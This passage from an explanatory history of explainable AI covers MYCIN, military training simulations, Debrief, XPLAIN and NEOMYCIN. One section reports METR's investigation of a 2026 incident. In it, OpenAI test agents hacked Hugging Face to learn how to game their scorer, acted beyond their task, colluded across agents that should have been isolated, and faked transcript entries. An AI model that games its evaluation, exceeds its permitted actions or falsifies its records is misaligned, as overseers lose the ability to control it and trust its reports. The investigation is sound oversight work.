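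The numbers are also hard to interpret because many of them combine how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss it. *Rule Certainty Factors*, a page of course notes, reproduces a rule in which gram-negative rods in the blood of a burned patient point to *Pseudomonas* with a strength of 0.4. Other organisms can infect burns too, but the team gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who reads 0.4 as a probability will therefore miss that it partly reflects the organism's danger.

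How people divided up the rules also affected the numbers. Suppose any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a strength of 0.5. If a patient has all three, a single rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives 0.5, while three separate rules raise the strength to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The team encouraged rule writers to use separate rules. They knew about the discrepancy but doubted it mattered much in practice, since the program's decisions were good.

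### Why not streptococcus?

A doctor who expected a different organism may find nothing about it in the trace. In another example from Scott and colleagues, she asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The program searches for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and finds only Rule 033. It looks up the rule in the history tree and reports that the rule was never tried, because its second condition requires a round organism and the program already had evidence that this one was not round. If she asks why it was not round, the program reports that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

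This partly answers the contrastive questions that Miller found people ask. The program works out the answer after making the decision, but builds it from the same rules and record. It can also handle a question based on a mistake. If the user asks why the program doesn't think the organism is *E. coli* when it does, the program explains how it reached that conclusion.

The program can only report what blocked the rules it has. If the experts never wrote a rule for a rare organism, no rule about it can fail, and the organism's absence from the list of suspects is no evidence against it. The program also doesn't compare two candidates. In one consultation it gave *E. coli* 0.74 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* 0.4, and a doctor who wanted to know why the first scored higher would have had to ask about each and compare the answers herself.

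The program processed such questions crudely, by matching the doctor's words against a dictionary of about 1,400 terms and some 50 patterns. This was workable because the vocabulary of infectious disease is so specific. The program did not keep track of the conversation, so the doctor had to name the organism every time. When the team later examined the program's poor answers, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the doctor already knew.

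### What doctors said they wanted

The team had assumed from early on that doctors would not accept advice from a program that could not explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption with a questionnaire, described in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, and first published the results in 1981. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors, a response rate of 41 per cent.

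The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 to +2. Explaining its diagnoses and treatment decisions came first:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
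| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors didn't have to choose between explanations and accuracy in the survey, so their answers don't show that they cared more about explanations. The two statements about accuracy required the program never to be wrong, which few doctors would expect of a colleague. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself, and would probably reject one that gave "dogmatic advice", however accurate.

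The sample is a weakness because nearly everyone in it was an academic or had academic ties. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and says the results might not hold for doctors across the country, but its recommendations a page later say there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The physicians were also rating what they would want from a system, and doctors who want an explanation may still ignore it or trust it too much. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so it offers little evidence of what doctors would have done with its explanations.

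### What the record depends on

MYCIN could explain its steps because they were stored as symbols that people had written. Doctors supplied the rules in terms that other doctors use, and the program ran and printed each rule from the same stored text. So when WHY displays Rule 037, the explanation of that step can hardly differ from the computation. Scott and colleagues required the program to use knowledge similar to a doctor's to reach similar answers, but not to reason as a doctor would.

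The guarantee is weaker for the rule interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when. The explanation routines never examined that code. Programmers wrote what they knew about it into each routine, so if someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the program would have described a procedure it no longer followed. The English wording has a similar weakness. One question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer depended on the doctor answering and the expert who wrote the rule meaning the same thing by that word.

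A complete record also soon becomes too long to read. When the doctor asks how the program used a single fact, the organism's need for oxygen, the reply lists 17 rules by number: three that used the fact, five that failed because of it and nine that would have used it but did not succeed. She has to ask again to see what any of them contains. In another example, a doctor asks whether the program obtained a blood count. The replies are accurate, but none summarises the others, and she needs three more requests to learn that the count would have mattered only if the organism might be a contaminant. The program never checked this because, among other things, it had not identified a particular kind of *Corynebacterium* as a possibility.

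The rules also don't include the reasons they are true, which was the main point of William Clancey's later criticism. If the doctor asks why catching an infection outside hospital points to the Enterobacteriaceae, the program can only show her Rule 037 again.

Scott and colleagues note that some rule-based systems always try their rules in a fixed order. If nobody had a medical reason for that order, a doctor who wants to know why the system asked about burns before asking about surgery can learn only that somebody entered the burns rule first.

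When a doctor asks why MYCIN didn't use Rule 112, the program prints an explanation like this one. To identify the organism, MYCIN needed information about an earlier organism. Getting that information required finding out whether the present organism needed oxygen, which in turn required its category. Rule 112 could have supplied the category, but only if the identity had already been established, so MYCIN skipped the rule to avoid circular reasoning. If it had started by looking for the category, it would have met the same circle at a different point and skipped Rule 031 instead. The explanation is accurate, but it describes only the program's search, not the patient.

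## Explaining what simulated soldiers and other agents did

MYCIN dealt with one patient at a time and stopped whenever it needed information, so a doctor could ask about a step as it happened. The US Army began using the game Full Spectrum Command to train infantry captains in 2002. Its players can't ask about each action as it happens, because the game controls up to 200 soldiers and civilians at once, and most of them act while the player is looking somewhere else. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how the game explained the characters' behaviour afterwards.

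### From the captain's order to a soldier behind a wall

The player commands a company of about 120 soldiers in a copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before the mission he fills in a grid with a task for each platoon in each phase. During the mission he sees only what his character could see, and his character may be far from the fighting. He can change his orders by radio. Afterwards he and an instructor replay the mission from any angle in what the Army calls an after-action review.

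Suppose he has ordered 2nd Platoon to clear a building. A part of the game called the Command AI breaks up the task and the platoon together:

1. The task "clear building" becomes "secure building perimeter" and "assault building". One squad takes the perimeter, and the other squads form an assault unit.
2. "Assault building" becomes a "clear floor" task for each floor. Squads take the floors in a set order, one at a time.
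3. "Clear floor" becomes several "clear room" tasks, each for a fire team of four soldiers. A team that finishes one room can take another on the same floor.
4. "Clear room" becomes a set of movement orders that send each soldier to a position from which he can dominate the room.

A second part, the Control AI, plans the soldiers' paths and handles reactions such as taking cover or returning fire. A unit can also abandon its task. For example, if it loses too many soldiers, the survivors look for cover and report heavy casualties by radio.

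The captain orders a platoon to clear a building, then sees a soldier lying behind a wall. The soldier may be guarding the perimeter or waiting for another squad to finish the floor below. Someone may have just shot at him, or his unit may have given up. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would either conclude their orders made no difference or blame the AI for failures their own orders had caused.

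### What the game wrote down

During the mission the game writes five kinds of record to a log, each with the time:

| Record | When the game writes it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon fire | one character shoots at another | weapon, range, chance of a hit, effect |
| Unit generation | the player or the AI forms a unit | parent unit, purpose, size, task |
| Unit update | a unit changes | formation, purpose, task, status |
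| Task generation | a unit receives a task | unit, status, parent task |
| Task update | a task's status changes | new status |

A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of these records. Before the review, the explainer reads them all and marks nine kinds of key event on a timeline. Six are deaths and injuries, counted separately for friendly soldiers, enemies and civilians. The other three are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy and the start and completion of a platoon's task. Clusters of marks usually indicate parts of the mission worth replaying.

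Simple rules define these events. "First contact", for example, is the first time a member of the unit fires at the enemy, so the timeline doesn't show contact for a unit that comes under fire but doesn't shoot back.

The parent task is the most useful field for an explanation. A program could use it to trace a fire team's clearing of a room up through the tasks for the floor and the assault to the captain's order, much as MYCIN's WHY command moved up its tree of goals. But the log records only that the status changed and when, with no field for the condition that made a soldier shoot or a unit abandon its task.

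Several of the people who built the next explainer, including van Lent, later listed other gaps in the log. Their paper, *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues), reports that the log left out the captain's grid of orders, so they had to change the game's source code to save it. The log also gave no positions between events, so if a soldier walked across town without firing or changing task, his route was not recorded.

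They print six lines of the log that cover 0.002 seconds, in which the game creates a task and then updates it several times. The updates only fill in details, but read literally, they describe a soldier who keeps changing his mind about what to do. A soldier who really did keep changing his mind later in the battle might leave very similar records.

### Five questions

During the replay, the user can click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon:

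- What is the platoon's mission?
- What is the platoon's mission status?
- How is the platoon task organized?
- How many soldiers are in the platoon?
- What is the platoon's ammo status?

The program answers by filling in blanks in prepared sentences. A typical reply to the second question begins "2nd platoon's clear building task is active", then adds that 1st squad is securing the perimeter and 2nd squad's assault is waiting.

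Van Lent and colleagues' ideal was a chain running from "the user's order, through the AI's knowledge and inference, to the resulting behavior". The first two answers give the top of this chain, the order and the subtasks directly below it. The third describes how the platoon split up, and the last two are a head count and an ammunition check. A user who learns that 2nd squad is waiting may guess that it is waiting for the perimeter, but the answers don't include that reason. None of them explains why the soldier the user clicked on is behind a wall.

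Earlier versions answered questions about squads and fire teams. The team removed those answers to keep captains focused on platoons, their immediate subordinates, and because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Some departures from doctrine had ended up in the game because experts disagreed about how to interpret it and the developers were short of time. Van Lent and colleagues say that watching the soldiers did not reveal these departures.

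The explanations therefore revealed these faults better than the replay did, and the team withdrew the explanations. This was defensible for trainees, who might have learned the wrong drill from an official-looking answer. Instructors and developers had more use for the detailed version, because removing an explanation does not correct the behaviour it describes.

The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003 with soldiers on the captains' course. Of these soldiers, 88 per cent rated its realism "excellent" or "adequate", 60 per cent thought it had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. They ranked their own troops' behaviour as the most important thing for the game to get right, followed by the enemy's. The evaluation did not test the explainer, and the results do not mention it, so soldiers could have rated the game highly without asking any of the five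 questions.

Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged the game's main limitation, which was that it could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" Its description of the task gave the order of the two steps but not the reason for it. They thought it unwieldy to write a reason into every task by hand, and preferred to have the game plan its tasks from first principles so that it could retrace the planning when someone asked. Without the reason, a captain with only one squad left could not learn from the game whether the perimeter was still worth securing.

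### Rerunning a pilot's decision

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that could already identify what mattered to a decision without storing the reasons for it. Johnson built it for TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. In his example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. After the mission, the user asks why the pilot started using its weapons.

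During the flight, Debrief saves the pilot's working memory at each important decision. To explain a decision, such as the choice to use weapons, it restores the memory from that moment, disconnects the flight simulator and runs the pilot's decision-making program again. If the pilot makes the same choice, Debrief removes one item from the memory and repeats the run. If the choice then changes, the item must have mattered, and Debrief tests each of its parts in the same way.

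Debrief needed seven reruns with altered memories to explain this decision. It used two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find the relevant facts about it, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft and reduced the distance. When the user asked why the rules allowed an attack, Debrief replied that the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this.

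The answers list the facts the decision depended on, together with an alternative, which is close to what Miller found people want. They leave out the individual rules that the pilot's program used. Johnson regarded this as an advantage, since more than 6,000 rules fire in a typical run and most concern the programming. Because Debrief runs the same program that made the decision, it does not have to rely on anyone's description of how that program works.

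The method has trouble explaining decisions that depend on something being absent. If the pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is nearby, its memory may contain nothing for Debrief to remove. Programmers can avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", but they have to think of it beforehand.

Removing one item at a time can also miss two causes when either would have been sufficient. For example, if the pilot's own identification and the surveillance plane's report were each enough, removing either one would not change the decision, so Debrief would classify both as irrelevant. It could also test pairs, but a memory with 20 items has 190 pairs.

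Johnson showed the explanations to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who found them extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They kept asking why the simulated pilot believed what it mentioned, so he added a type of question about beliefs. He reports no scores and no comparison with pilots who lacked the explanations.

Van Lent and colleagues borrowed Debrief's idea of logging a mission and examining the log afterwards. They left out its reruns because these relied on features of Soar, the software that ran the pilot, and their game, Full Spectrum Command, lacked those features. The game could therefore show a captain that a platoon was low on ammunition, but not whether the shortage had affected what the platoon did.

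### The right action for the wrong reason

In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt tested how much people miss when they can only watch an agent. They gave twelve software testers and engineers a description of how a simulated pilot should intercept an enemy aircraft, then played three recordings. The pilot did everything correctly in one, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the intercept too early in the third. Half the participants saw only basic flight information, such as positions and speeds. The others also had a panel that displayed the pilot's goals and explained its decisions.

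Both groups were good at detecting mistakes that showed in the pilot's flying. But when the pilot took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reasons, the error was sometimes impossible to detect from its flying alone. Most people with the explanation panel detected errors more consistently and described the pilot's decision-making better. However, each group had only six people, and the panel also displayed the enemy's range and bearing, which might alone explain why its users were more accurate about distances.

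The panel's explanations came from a separate program that monitored the pilot. It combined the trace with a file describing the pilot's design, including its goals and the conditions for pursuing them. Keeping the explainer separate made it easier to use with other simulated agents and left the pilot free to fly. Taylor and colleagues accepted that this also put the explainer a step away from the pilot's actual decisions. It produced a reconstructed explanation, a chain of reasoning built after the decision to make the result understandable, which need not follow the system's own steps. The file could also become inconsistent with the pilot's program, as MYCIN's explanation routines could with its rule interpreter.

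### One explainer for several simulations

*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes an explainer designed to work with more than one program. It credits the 2004 paper on Full Spectrum Command with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence" (van Lent is an author of both), but criticises that paper's explainer and Debrief for being tied to particular AI systems. In its design, a database holds the simulation's log and a description of the behaviours available to its characters. Separate components look up the facts, turn them into English, keep track of the conversation and run the display, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the rest.

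The first version for a tactical simulation let students question individual soldiers on both sides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a conversation in which the student goes to simulation time 4:16 and an enemy soldier called Gligoric reports, "I am currently withdrawing." When the student asks about his health at the same simulation time, he replies, "I have been killed in action." Presumably the program looked up his task and his health separately and had no rule that dead soldiers cannot withdraw.

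The explainer could not give reasons for actions by looking up facts. For example, before a fire team enters a room, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The simulation stored this as an ordered list of steps, so the explainer could report which step came next but not what the grenade was for. Gomboc and colleagues compared 18 questions that a user might ask this simulation or Full Spectrum Command, and none begins with "why".

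They recommended that simulations log the goal each planned action serves and the condition that triggers each reaction, and that the logs distinguish orders, plans and reflexes. Those records would have shown why the captain's soldier was behind the wall. They warned that adding such logging to a finished simulation would require extensive revision.

Core and colleagues could not ask every developer to start again, so they described three ways of obtaining the missing information:

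| How the simulation stores behaviour | How the explainer gets it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with goals, preconditions and effects | imports it automatically | few simulations store all of this |
| If-then rules | people label the relevant parts of each rule, then the program imports them | the labels can go out of date |
| Step-by-step code | people write a separate description | they must repeat every later change, and an expert has to supply the reasons |

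Rules need labels because their conditions serve different purposes. "Has ammunition" is a precondition for firing a weapon, while "a friendly soldier is in the way" is a reason to stop. Another condition may exist only to prevent the rule from running twice, which isn't useful to include in an explanation.

### Why the doctor refused

Core and colleagues made the most progress with a simulation that had no fighting. The student plays an Army captain who must persuade a doctor named Perez to move his clinic, because the captain's unit is planning an operation nearby. In the sample conversation, the doctor asks whether the Army is going to attack. The captain says yes, and the doctor refuses to move.

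In the review, the student asks the doctor why the negotiation failed and gets the reply "I no longer trusted the Captain." The student then asks how the conversation affected the doctor's solidarity with the captain, meaning his sense that they shared the same goals. It decreased. Asked why, the doctor says that the captain was committing to something the doctor did not want. Together, these answers form a chain of reasoning:

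1. The captain confirmed the attack.
2. The doctor did not want an attack, so his solidarity with the captain fell.
3. His trust fell with it.
4. He ended the negotiation.

Unlike the platoon reports, this explanation runs from what the user did, through the character's knowledge, to the character's behaviour. This was possible because the simulation already had rules connecting solidarity with trust, and the team wrote English versions of the relevant ones. Each answer covers a single step, so the student has to put the chain together. The program also hid the question about why solidarity had fallen until the student asked whether it had changed. When the student in the example did not ask that, the automated tutor told him to ask question 6, which was not yet on his menu.

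Hundreds of rules governed the doctor's conversation and reasoning, but the team had covered only those about trust and had not yet evaluated the system. Connecting the explainer to the simulation still helped the simulation's developers, because importing the model of the doctor's physical actions revealed bugs in that model.

### Ranking the evidence behind an answer

Users of language models that call other programs are in much the same position as the captain. They ask for advice, and the model consults several databases and returns a recommendation. In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose a "Filtered Decision Log", a panel beside the answer that gives a short rationale and ranks the sources by their apparent influence. They base the ranking on the trace of the model's tool calls instead of asking the model which sources it used, because its reply would come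 from the same process that the panel is meant to check.

In one invented case, a model gives career advice to a mathematics student. His grades and projects suggest a job involving numbers, while his social media activity suggests an interest in politics. The program gives each source a score:

S = 0.4A + 0.3R + 0.2P + 0.1D

A is the similarity in meaning between the source and the final answer. R is its average similarity to the model's intermediate reasoning steps, and P is the share of those steps to which it is more than slightly similar. D is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of steps. If there are no such steps, the program redistributes the weights:

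S = 0.8A + 0.2D

For the social media profile, A was 0.68 and D was 1, so the score was 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74, the highest of the five. Any source without reasoning steps receives 0.2 of this, whatever its content.

The scores measure resemblance, and Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores do not show what caused the answer. A source may agree with the answer without having influenced it. In their investment example, four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66. They take this order as a sign that the model gave more weight to company accounts than to news, but a difference of 0.04 is weak evidence for that.

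Removing a source and running the model again gives better evidence, as it did in Debrief. Without the social media profile, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist. The team tried removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sources in three cases and measured how similar the new answer was to the original:

| Case | Highest-ranked source removed | Lowest-ranked source removed |
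|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The highest-ranked source made more difference in all three cases, but a ranking no better than chance would produce that result one time in eight. The paper also doesn't report how much the answers vary when the model runs again with nothing removed.

Of 50 people who tried the panel, 46 said it helped them understand and trust the recommendation. All 50 worked in AI or studied computing, and nobody used a version without the panel for comparison.

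### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out the reasons for a real attack from the records the attackers left. OpenAI was testing whether AI agents, language models that can operate computers, could use specified weaknesses to break into software. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour.

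METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had given a different explanation in the weeks after the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

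The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and wrote that they knew this. They had already found another way to produce the codes that would prove success, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by the wrong method. Information about the scorer might have helped them get around that problem, while stolen answers would not have. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents were acting on a false belief, much as the car relied on an outdated map, and an observer who saw only the attack would have had little reason to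 suspect this.

METR also looked at why individual agents took part. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and because they tended to help other agents.

The evidence for these conclusions is incomplete and in places false. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and most transcripts had gaps. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false entries, because agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases. MYCIN could not edit its own history tree, so its users did not have to consider this possibility.

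The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately misled it.

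The investigators also could not use Debrief's method on most of the attackers, because about 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Nobody could restore one of these copies to the moment before it joined, remove its belief about the scorer and see whether it still attacked. METR had to rely on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning may not accurately reflect the computation behind it. The messages help somewhat, because the agents used them to divide up the work and so needed to say what they were trying to achieve. The purpose of the attack as a whole is therefore more certain than any single agent's reason for joining.

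OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report points out.

The Decoder reported that METR had already called on AI companies to investigate both the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. The August investigation covered what the agents were trying to do, but not how training had produced agents that would do it.

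## Giving the reasons behind the rules

MYCIN's complete record of its reasoning could not show a doctor why its rules were sound. One rule, about an antibiotic, was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline". If a doctor asks why the program rejected tetracycline for a six-year-old, a complete trace shows her the child's age, the rule and the rejection. The trace would look just as good if someone had typed 8 in the rule when they meant 18.

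William Clancey ran into this problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he recalls his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey wrote out the steps between the child's age and the advice:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
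2. The drug settles in the growing bones, through a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
4. Dark teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not prescribe the drug.

A doctor who knows these steps knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, she may decide that dark teeth are the lesser harm and prescribe tetracycline. The steps do not explain why the age limit is 8 rather than 7 or 9.

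The chain of reasons could also go on for much longer. A curious student might ask how chelation works, and the answer soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's solution was to stop at something the listener already understands, so the stopping point varies from listener to listener. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already understand why a child shouldn't have black ones.

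A reason can be satisfying but false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis rather than viral or fungal meningitis. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid. It would be a bad guide to the rule's exceptions because the mechanism it describes doesn't exist.

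MYCIN's rules about causes need an explanation of the steps between cause and effect, but many of its other rules need much less. Some identify an organism by its properties, some apply a definition, and some state ordinary facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Clancey thought it was enough to say what kind of rule each of these was.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's main example is Rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. It applies if the patient has meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is taking corticosteroids. The rule then suggests *E. coli* with a strength of 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2, or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

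He found three kinds of knowledge behind this rule that MYCIN did not state:

| Kind of knowledge | Question it answers | Answer for the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why consider this now? | The doctor is looking for anything that would widen the range of possible causes. |
| Structure | How do the rule's terms fit into medicine? | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences. The three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. |
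| Support | Why is the rule true? | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

Support is what the earlier sections called justification.

The strategy affected what MYCIN did, but the people who wrote the rule had left it implicit in the order of the conditions. The program established that the patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, because a doctor works from the general to the specific. On the screen, the four conditions looked as if they could come in any order.

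Another rule links alcoholism to meningitis and requires the patient to be older than 17. The age condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. A doctor who reads the rule could easily conclude that being an adult is itself a risk factor.

To show what support for a rule might look like, Clancey and his colleagues wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. The explanation left out that the organism normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to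 the membranes around the brain. A doctor can fill in these steps, but a first-year student might not be able to.

### Doctors who could not say why

The experts who supplied the rules may not be able to give the missing reasons. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Clancey gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this was.

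He explains that the steps between age and tetracycline are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. Some doctors may have forgotten the steps or never learned them.

This makes the experts' reasons unreliable, though it doesn't make the rules wrong. An expert who has to give a reason for each of 500 rules may invent some of the reasons, as the shoppers with the identical stockings perhaps did. But a justification has to show that a rule is right, not explain why the expert follows it, so a textbook or a clinical trial can provide one even if no expert had it in mind.

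Only the person who wrote a rule knows the purpose of each condition in it. When Clancey's team later reorganised MYCIN's rules, they spent many hours with the people who wrote them, working out what the conditions were for. Writing this down at the start would have taken less time.

### Writing the program from its reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer had reasons for each step, but the program works without them, so nobody stores them. To fix this, Swartout had a computer write the program from medical facts and general principles, and record how it did so.

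Swartout tried this on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. They asked how the program calculated things, what its questions meant and why its advice was reasonable. One asked why the dose was temporarily reduced. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

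The advisor could not have given that answer, because it produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list. The doctor had to guess that this meant a smaller dose.

XPLAIN, Swartout's replacement, starts from two stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, high calcium increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. Too much digitalis also increases automaticity. The domain principles are general methods for treating patients, and XPLAIN combines them with the facts to write the code:

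1. It breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity".
2. It finds a principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug. The principle is to look for conditions that cause a danger the drug also causes, and to reduce the dose if the patient has one of them.
3. It searches the model for such conditions. High calcium qualifies, because both it and digitalis increase automaticity. So does low potassium.
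4. It fills in the principle to get "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis", and does the same for potassium.
5. It decides what to do if a patient has both conditions. After checking that neither causes the other and that their effects add up, it arranges for the program to make both reductions, one after the other. It makes each reduction by multiplying, since repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.
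6. It continues until only basic operations remain, such as comparing or multiplying two numbers.

In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13 and the threshold is 11. The finished program therefore multiplies the dose by 0.8:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

When the program prompts for the calcium level, the doctor can type "why?" The answer is that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that high calcium also increases automaticity, and that the program therefore reduces the dose if calcium is high. XPLAIN produces this answer by looking up the principle that led to the current step and the facts used to apply it. It also points out the similarity to low potassium, which it has already explained. It leaves out record-keeping steps that would confuse a doctor.

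This justification accurately describes how the step got into the program. If someone deleted the link between calcium and automaticity from the model and ran XPLAIN again, both the calcium check and its explanation would disappear.

However, the justification explains why the dose should be reduced, but not by how much. XPLAIN prompted its developer for numerical weights such as 0.8 while it was generating the program. The old advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was above 10, and the same printed reason would have fit those numbers equally well, so it doesn't tell a doctor why the dose should fall by a fifth rather than a quarter.

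Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied their dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to rebuild this step, myxedema did not meet the requirement that its effects add to those of the other conditions. He found in the medical literature that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves the body. The old program's trace could not have revealed the error, because the program had applied the mistaken rule correctly.

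XPLAIN cannot guard against a false fact in the domain model and would print it just as it prints a true one, but at least someone can then look for the error. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) proposed that a system use stored justifications to trace its failures to the beliefs that might have caused them.

XPLAIN rebuilt large parts of the advisor but not all of it, and it could not explain its own checks. If a doctor asked why a patient with high calcium and low potassium needed both reductions, it could not answer, although Swartout acknowledged that the question was partly medical.

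Swartout and colleagues took the idea further in the Explainable Expert System. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, describes how the system added explicit knowledge about how to reason and what terms mean, then compiled its working rules from all of this. Few developers adopted it. Barzilay and colleagues suggest that the extra work seemed pointless to people whose job was to make the system reach the right answer.

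### Stating the strategy

Clancey's team rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN to make its diagnostic strategy explicit. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how NEOMYCIN keeps the method of diagnosis separate from the medical facts. The method consists of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules that determine what to do next, all stated without mentioning medicine.

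In their sample consultation, a 42-year-old woman called Mary has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characterising feature of a headache. The user can also ask for an abstract version, which gives the same reason without mentioning headaches. Typing WHY again moves the explanation up to the task above, which is to consider any recent findings thoroughly.

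Later NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently. MYCIN would have cited a rule that depends on the answer. NEOMYCIN explains that it is looking generally into her medical history to get a fuller picture, and that it still has general questions to ask. A student can use that approach with a different patient.

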